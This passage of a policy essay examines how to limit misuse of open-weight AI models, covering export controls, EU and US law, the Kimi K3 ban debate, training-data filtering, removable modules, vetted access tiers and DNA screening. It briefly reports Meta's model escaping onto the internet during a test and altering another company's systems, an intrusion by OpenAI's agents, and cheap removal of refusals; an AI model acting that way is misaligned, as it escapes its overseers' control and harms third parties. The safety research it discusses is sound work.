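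**Export controls on chips** limit training. They apply to companies that sell processors, and the US Commerce Department issues licences and checks compliance. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule meant to stop this. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power. The limit is equal to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. At the rate assumed above, 330 processors would take almost two and a half years to reach 10^25 operations, though newer ones are faster.

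The rule will work only if the Commerce Department enforces it. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes an investigation the department opened in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The new rule also requires licences for chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion.

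Chip controls do not stop a small actor from running a model that is already public. They might slow the Chinese developers who publish many of the best open models, which would delay small actors' access to the next model. If the controls lengthened the general lag between open and closed models from three months to a year, defenders would have nine more months to prepare.

**Identity checks at cloud providers** could in principle cover people who use models as well as those who train them. The November rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users. It would not cover a small actor elsewhere who rents processors to run a downloaded model. Kimi K3 runs on eight to about 64 processors, far below the limit of 330. A rule that covered rentals of eight processors would also cover many ordinary businesses, because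 renting that many costs only about $16 an hour at the price in the example.

Checking identities would still help, since a malicious renter would leave a record or have to use a false name. But a cloud company that rents out processors doesn't necessarily see what runs on them, and a malicious renter with a respectable job would pass the check. An essay in Just Security objects to applying export controls to open models themselves, because developers would have to check who downloads a model, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about domestic misuse.

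**Policing home computers** would be harder still. Kimi K3's weights fit on an ordinary external hard drive, and smaller models fit on a phone. To stop people from using forbidden weights at home, a government would have to search private files or make every powerful processor report its activity. Owners could encrypt the files or disconnect the machine. A monitoring system would also have to distinguish a forbidden model from a permitted one, a video game or a scientific simulation. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of 500 million computers, the police would have 500,000 false leads. In a state with a right-to-compute law, such a programme would probably also be illegal.

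It is therefore most practical to regulate developers, large data centres and the websites that distribute model weights. Once the weights have spread beyond them, the remaining measures are much more intrusive and work less well.

### The law in December 2026

Four sets of rules matter most for American and European developers.

| Rules | Status | What triggers the main duties | Do they cover open weights? |
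|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Closely follows California | Probably, as in California |
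| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | A classified test of hacking ability | The framework leaves them out |

**The EU AI Act** has two levels of duties. The first applies to developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission generally identifies by training computation above 10^23 operations. These developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Article 53* exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties if their weights, architecture and usage information are public and their licence lets people use, modify and distribute them freely. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

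The exemption ends once a model reaches the 10^25 threshold and counts as having "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

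These are real obligations, but the developer does most of the checking. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety, security and outside evaluations, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

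In September a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company hosting a model could comply by switching it off in Europe. If the model's weights were open, the Commission could make the developer and European websites stop distributing it, but could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

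The Act also exempts most people who modify someone else's model from a provider's duties, which apply only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the 1.2 × 10^25-operation model, a third is 4 × 10^24. Someone who spent $200 on removing its refusals, at $2 per processor-hour, would use about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 28,000 times less than the limit. The exemption covers a clinic that adapts a model to its own records, but it also covers a person who makes the model more dangerous.

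**California's SB 53** mainly requires developers to be open about safety. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon.

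Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53, because the definition includes making a model available for modification or copying. The law also limits the marginal-risk argument. Developers can disregard dangerous information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than another AI model. A developer therefore cannot treat its model's advice as harmless because a rival's open model gives the same advice.

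SB 53 does not set a standard that a model must meet or require a state agency to approve releases. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the stricter duties begin. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, might become catastrophically dangerous and need another law. It also told the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, favouring definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

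Governor Kathy Hochul signed **New York's RAISE Act** in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments weakened it, bringing it close to SB 53. They replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with SB 53's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and a later one $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

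**The executive order of 2 June 2026**, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the main federal measure. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose which partners get early access.

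The White House showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out American open-weight models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A developer could therefore publish the weights of a model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen without facing even a voluntary test under the federal framework.

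MacCarthy points to an odd result of excluding open models from the review. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, which would exempt it from review even though the reason for reviewing it has not changed. MacCarthy also doubts that the framework is voluntary for closed developers, since the government could threaten to impose export controls on a company that refuses.

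The American government had already used export controls on hosted models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government could restrict access this way because Anthropic held the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an earlier American export rule, from January 2025, that covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration later dropped that rule.

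### Kimi K3 and the proposed bans

The dispute over open weights became acute in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The model scored near the top of general benchmarks and cost much less to use than comparable American models.

American officials had considered restricting Chinese models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. The department also drafted rules under its powers to protect supply chains, and security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models'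 security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped all of these plans, but some of those officials had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared.

The order on hosting would have bound cloud companies rather than developers or users. Since nobody can guarantee that a large model is secure, it might in effect have been a ban. It would have raised the price of running a large Chinese model for a small actor without suitable hardware, but someone with their own machines or a foreign host could still have run one. Because the order concerned security breaches, it is not clear that a host would have been liable for a customer who used the model to plan an attack.

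In the week before Moonshot published the weights, officials accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned large-scale, covert distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". Moonshot denied the accusation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought Fable 5 came out too late for Kimi K3 to have gained much from it, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI also doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance.

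Other proposals included emergency economic powers, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, and compulsory disclosure. Critics replied that the measures would hurt American companies and fail to affect the people who cause harm. Uren pointed out that Hugging Face had just used a Chinese open model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that companies should take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the International Trade Commission, which can already bar infringing products.

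Amodei also opposed a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not make the public safer, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A company like Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, would obey the ban, while someone planning an attack would download the weights anyway.

Amodei proposed three measures instead:

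- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo compulsory safety testing.

The first two measures, chip controls and distillation limits, mainly address Amodei's greater worry, that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has. That danger is the same whether or not a model's weights are public, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. These two measures would affect small actors only indirectly, by slowing developers that American law cannot reach. The third measure, testing, deals with misuse directly. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, and that China would have to take part.

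The case for limiting distillation depends on how much distillation improves a model. Amodei believes it can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. If Lambert and Ball are right about Kimi K3, stopping distillation would gain less time than he expects. Hosts can already limit it without new laws. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

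No ban followed, and by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials in November were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because it would discourage such use without a new restriction.

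### Could a ban reach small actors at all?

MacCarthy thinks opponents exaggerate how easily people could get round a ban on a dangerous open model. Governments still outlaw guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws. Most users download weights from sites like Hugging Face and run large models on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's computers, and a US ban could bind all of these companies. The banned model would survive in the hidden markets that sell stolen credit cards, where ordinary users would not want to go.

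How much a ban reduces the risk depends on which users it stops. Suppose a million people would use a model and ten of them want to cause mass harm. A ban that stops 99% of all users but only five of those ten would only halve the risk. People with the strongest motives are likely to search hardest for a copy. Some of them may still lack the skill to find a reliable one and set it up without the usual services, and a model might also help these people most.

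A ban is easier to enforce before a model is published, when it only has to stop one developer from releasing a file, than after a month of downloads, when there may be hundreds of thousands of copies. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* therefore recommends testing Chinese models quickly, publishing the results, and using them to justify restrictions on particular models and uses. American and British testers assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities no more than a few days after its weights appeared and found it well behind the leading models. Officials who based a ban on its general benchmark scores would have treated it as more dangerous than that assessment indicated.

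### Capture, cost and foreign developers

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, argues that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that these companies or their allies approach the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that if customers decide a free model is good enough, the closed company's lost sales are the result of ordinary competition and not a matter for the state.

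This is a strong objection to a ban on all open weights or all Chinese models, since either would remove harmless competitors. It has less force against a rule that applies only to models with a particular dangerous ability, whoever made them, though much depends on how the rule is designed. Hassabis's industry body would give large companies more influence than a government tester would, but a public regulator could supervise it. The American framework is open to suspicion because its benchmark is classified and its terms are unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether the government treats one company better than another.

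Small developers also worry about cost. A $2 million test would be 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but could exceed the whole budget of a university project. California and New York avoid most of this problem by placing their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, and Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely. Under a revenue threshold, however, a start-up or volunteer group could distil a dangerous model cheaply and escape the stricter duties. An exemption based on ability does not have this gap, because every developer could run a short, cheap screening test and only models with alarming results would need the full test.

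The government could pay for testing. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would fund a robust testing operation at CAISI. If CAISI spent the whole sum on testing 30 models a year, it would have $2 million for each.

Foreign release is the hardest of the three objections to answer. If the United States restricted its own open models, developers abroad could publish comparable ones, and small actors everywhere could download them. According to another essay in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push governments, universities and start-ups around the world towards Chinese models. These users could then be left with whatever weak safeguards those models have.

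MacCarthy would require both foreign and domestic models to pass the tests before being sold in the United States. This would give companies that want American customers a reason to comply, and give the US government something to offer China in negotiations. Developers that give their weights away and earn nothing in America would have much less reason to comply. China's own interests may matter more. Uren reports that the Chinese government has been considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models, and expects it to grow uneasy about powerful models with easily removed safeguards.

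Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would suffer from a pandemic too. Agreement on hacking would be harder, since both governments want their own spies to be able to hack. A narrow agreement not to publish models that fail a shared biological test would leave most of the trade in open models alone, and would remove the easiest way for a small actor to get a model that fails. But one capable developer in a country outside the agreement could undo this by publishing one such model.

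## Ways to keep access wide while making misuse harder

A developer whose model fails a biological safety test could train a version without the dangerous knowledge and publish that, while offering the full version only to approved laboratories. Governments can also make attacks harder whichever model an attacker uses, for example by controlling the sale of synthetic DNA. A method is most useful if it stops small actors, keeps working once the weights are public and places little burden on legitimate users, but few methods do all three.

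### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Training a model to refuse requests doesn't remove its knowledge, so a developer may prefer to remove documents on a dangerous subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% to 9% of all documents. In the last stage of training, a less strict version used a second program to check whether the flagged documents were about the dangerous subject, and removed only about 5%. That check took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

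They measured the effect with harmless questions on related biology from a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on that test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than an unfiltered one, and did no better than chance when they could not compare the options. Their scores in other subjects did not fall.

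O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those protections but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

Ten thousand steps still takes little computing power. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100. The data is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology test belongs to a set of tests and documents that cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection about real weapons would take more expertise. A novice probably couldn't assemble one, but a trained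 virologist might. Only one person has to succeed, because others could then download the restored model, as they already download models with their refusals removed.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using a document the user gives it. The filtered models did well on questions about the dangerous subject when an accompanying passage contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find such a passage could read it themselves. This is a fair answer for a single fact, but a capable model could still help a novice by explaining and combining many papers.

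Rathi and Radford (2026) later made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a useful article with one unwanted passage could stay in the data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and did not get noticeably worse at other subjects, including biology. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is more than 1,000 times larger than any model they trained.

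Weaker filtering may achieve little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biological material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that the reduction had no substantial effect on its biology capabilities.

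Filtering is also less durable in specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences. Their largest filtered model was clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but no worse with other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored this ability, using at most about $80 of computing. Those sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would avoid the $200,000 cost of assembling the data.

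### Tamper resistance and removable modules

Several research groups are trying to make it harder to add dangerous knowledge to a model that lacks it. One method, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject. It works well alongside filtering because it also makes it harder for the model to use documents supplied to it. But O'Brien and colleagues found no combination of defences that withstood every attack they tried.

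*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) intervenes while the model is still learning. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting text from the removed documents. Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as the stand-in. With a model of about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as with filtering alone. That was only 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the amount used to train the model. A processor that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do the extra training in about half a minute. The protection grew with model size, so it may be more useful in a large model. The method also made the models somewhat worse at biology.

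In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. The project was a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic. Each layer of their model has a large shared core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the core learns from them only about half the time. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes it.

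Researchers trained a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Switching the modules on or off gives 16 possible versions from one training run, while filtering the training data requires a separate run for each version. When the data was badly labelled, the modular method also let through much less of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did. With labels on only half the training documents, the modular model without its modules did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computation. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 85%.

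With this method, a developer could publish a model's weights without the virology module and host the complete model for vetted researchers. But Roland and colleagues have tested it only on models with up to 5 billion weights, and their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of data for restoring each subject. They expect someone with more data to recover part of the removed knowledge.

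### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Dangerous biological knowledge consists largely of precise facts and techniques found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering it out of training data works. Filtering has been much less successful against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which a model can learn without any precise knowledge.

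Hacking depends heavily on general programming ability. A model can learn how software fails from ordinary code, manuals and discussions of bugs, and can practise by running programs and seeing what happens. A developer that removed all of this material would have a model that could hardly write software. Offence and defence also use the same skills, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive work. Roland and colleagues removed a cybersecurity module, but they measured how well the model then predicted the text of cybersecurity papers, not whether it could break into a computer.

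Even in biology, a strict filter affects legitimate users because it removes harmless papers that contain flagged words. Doctors, teachers and vaccine researchers are the most likely to notice the loss. Most people who download a model to write software or summarise documents would notice no difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering very large datasets can be expensive and lower their quality.

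### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI tested deliberately more dangerous versions of gpt-oss before publishing it:

1. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could modify the model but not build one like it from scratch.
2. They trained one version to stop refusing, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.
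3. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its danger threshold, and with leading open models.
4. The non-profit SecureBio ran further biology tests.

The modified model did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests and about as well on average on SecureBio's. It could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach the threshold even after this training.

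The procedure is much more informative than counting refusals, and a company that publishes harmless models loses little by following it. However, Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they may have underestimated what attackers could already do with them. The test also cannot cover training methods that nobody has invented yet. A developer could allow for this by requiring an open model to score well below the danger threshold. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026) likewise recommends more cautious thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in Irregular's tests, so the company needs to do more to limit misuse of its models.

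### Who gets vetted access

Under a tiered policy, a developer publishes the weights of models that pass such tests, hosts the others, and reserves their riskiest abilities for vetted users. Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer publish weights only when there is credible evidence that it can control the risks. Hosting a model first can supply some of that evidence, because the developer sees what people try to do with it, though a careful attacker might wait until the weights are published.

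OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity. OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and by April it was expanding to thousands of people and hundreds of teams (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, 2026). Approved users get fewer refusals, and those in the highest tiers get a model made for defensive work. OpenAI may limit access for customers who don't want it to keep records of their requests.

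Anthropic has three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes. Defense Access covers the investigation of attacks and the analysis of flaws. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access is for a small number of organisations that test systems such as power grids and aircraft controls. Anthropic tried Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage hacking challenges, five times each, with the safeguards for different levels of access:

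| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Challenges completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The safeguards make it much harder for an ordinary customer to get help with an attack. They stop working if a model's weights are released, because anyone with the weights could ignore the access tiers. They also do little about models that are already public. Critics quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* argue that open models could already do some of what made Anthropic's Mythos famous.

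Individual researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. They can apply for Defense Access only if they have a record of reporting flaws, which excludes newcomers. Reviews for Red Team Access can take weeks, which is too long for someone under attack. Others can't afford access, although *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in AI credits.

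Rare attackers are hard to screen out without turning away many honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply and ten of them are malicious. If vetting catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, it lets in one attacker and turns away about 5,000 legitimate users. A quick appeal process would help those users, as would a lower tier of access that requires only an identity check.

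At present, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whom to trust with access. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan to admit vetted officials at every level of American government with Anthropic's small consortium. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access. Officials may know more about threats than a company does, but a foreign hospital or a critic of the government has reason to worry about involving them. In June, US export rules led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer worldwide.

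Sharing decisions about access among several independent bodies would limit anyone's power to exclude rivals or opponents, but the risk of misuse depends on how many approvals an applicant needs. Suppose a malicious applicant has a 10% chance of fooling any one body. If any of ten bodies can grant access on its own, an applicant who tries them all has a 65% chance of getting in. If access instead requires approval from two bodies out of three, the chance is under 3%. An honest applicant whom each body approves 95% of the time would still get in more than 99% of the time. These figures assume that the bodies make mistakes independently. If all three relied on the same forged documents, a malicious applicant would be more likely to get in.

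### Giving defenders a head start

A developer that intends to publish a model can first give it to selected defenders. Other users have to wait, but they aren't permanently excluded.

The delay is useful only if defenders act in time, and Commey calculates the chance that they put protection in place before the weights become public and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance is:

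μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries find a substitute, and the second is the chance that either happens before the window closes. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries take three months (λ = 4) and the window lasts one year. The chance of a head start is 11%, and even an endless window would not raise it above one in nine. The table shows how this chance changes with each side's speed in a one-year window.

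| Average time to deploy protection | Average time to find a substitute | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 11% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 26% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 1 year | 79% |

In this example, faster deployment helps more than a longer window. The formula somewhat undervalues late defences, because protection that arrives after an adversary gets the model can still prevent later attacks. It also leaves out the possibility that a selected defender leaks the model.

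During such a window, between April and July 2026, Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems, according to Help Net Security. Yet Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the project had not reduced cyber risk enough. A window of several months may be enough for large companies, which can patch quickly. In biology, where defences take much longer to put in place, the same window would mainly give researchers time to study the threat.

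### Screening, detection and other outside defences

Defences outside the model work whether the attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or none at all. They also don't require anyone to decide who may use AI, though they can burden other people.

**Screening of DNA orders.** Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate purpose. Screening stops individuals and small groups at a physical step, obtaining the DNA, that a model's advice can't replace. Researchers who order ordinary sequences hardly notice the checks, but those who work on dangerous pathogens have to supply documents and may wait longer.

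Much of the screening of DNA orders has been voluntary. A 2024 American framework required recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind customers who pay for their own DNA, as most small actors would. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and American senators introduced a bill with a similar aim early in 2026.

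Under voluntary screening, an attacker can order from a company that doesn't screen, even if companies with 80% of the market do. Screening can also fail where it exists. With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers as a test, and 36 sent them. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2025 that screening software missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Compulsory screening would therefore need regular testing, shared warnings about suspicious customers, and rules for the benchtop machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA. It would not prevent attacks that use chemicals or pathogens stolen from a laboratory.

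More sensitive tests for pathogens in sewage or patients' samples would give earlier warning of an outbreak. If infections double every five days, a test that detects a new virus after 100 infections instead of 1,000 would give warning about 17 days earlier. Testing sewage raises modest privacy concerns because sewage mixes waste from thousands of people, but testing patients' samples raises larger ones.

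**Air filtration** reduces the amount of virus that people breathe in. In a room whose air is replaced twice an hour, a filter that cleans the equivalent of four more roomfuls an hour would cut the concentration of airborne particles by about two-thirds. The benefit is smaller if many particles already settle or decay. Using filters doesn't require deciding who is trustworthy, but they use electricity, make noise and need maintenance.

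**Faster patching** is the closest equivalent in cybersecurity. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects and sends engineers to help operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. OpenAI's Codex Security finds flaws and proposes fixes, and by April it had contributed to repairing more than 3,000 serious flaws. Giving maintainers tested fixes and paying people to review them would reduce the backlog more than sending another list of flaws. Operators of industrial equipment may still reasonably refuse updates that could interrupt a power supply.

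### Buterin's d/acc and its critics

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, wants defences like these to be a priority across all of technology. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he recommends speeding up technologies that make people harder to attack, such as clean indoor air, early warning of outbreaks and secure software. He calls this approach "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

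Buterin also makes the political argument that when defence is easy, people with different values can live alongside one another without a central authority to decide who is dangerous. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect its decentralised government from invaders. Defensive technology addresses part of the worry about Bostrom's surveillance system, because an air filter, for example, protects the people in a room without identifying who released a virus.

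Software tools can't be sorted neatly into defensive and offensive ones, and critics doubt that other technologies can be either. The objection is strong for general-purpose AI but weak for filters, masks and sewage monitoring, which are of little use to an attacker.

It is also unclear who would pay. Suppose a filter costs a café $500 a year, saves the owner $100 in expected illness costs, and saves customers and the people they meet $1,000. The owner would expect to lose $400 a year by buying it, even though its total benefits are more than twice its cost. Governments would probably have to subsidise or require many of Buterin's defences, so only the use of these defences would be decentralised, not their funding.

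The most serious objection is that defensive technology may arrive years after the models that make it necessary. Buterin addressed this in January 2025. He preferred to start with legal liability, but if that was not enough, he favoured building controls into AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Even a leading advocate of decentralised defence therefore thinks the world may need a central way to limit computing power. Such controls could slow the training of new models, but they would be a clumsy way to deal with a model that people had already downloaded.

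### Combining an open model, a vetted model and DNA screening

Suppose a developer trains a capable model with its dangerous virology knowledge in a removable module. The developer removes the module and, as a test, trains a copy of the remaining model to be as dangerous as possible. The copy still gives novices little help with pathogens, so the developer publishes the weights of the model without the module. Vetted laboratories can use the complete model on the developer's computers, and every DNA supplier has to screen its orders.

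Most people would keep nearly everything they want from open weights, including privacy and the freedom to adapt the model. Vaccine researchers would bear most of the burden, because they would have to apply for access and let a host see their work. A good researcher who isn't affiliated with a recognised institution might be refused.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to use the open model to make a contagious pathogen. If the missing knowledge stops 90% of them, 100 remain, and if screening stops 90% of those, 10 get through. But people who get past the first obstacle are likely to be more skilled. If 20 of the 100 are experts with a 50% chance of evading screening, and the other 80 have a 10% chance, 18 get through. Those 18 would still have to succeed in the laboratory, and detection and clean air could limit the harm if they did.

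Several kinds of attack would remain possible:

- An expert could put the missing knowledge back into the open model and share the result.
- A vetted scientist could misuse the complete model. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a researcher at an American army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. A vetting system would probably have approved him.
- A thief could steal the complete weights.
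- A state could use its own models and make its own DNA.
- A group like Aum Shinrikyo could make a chemical weapon, which requires no synthetic DNA.

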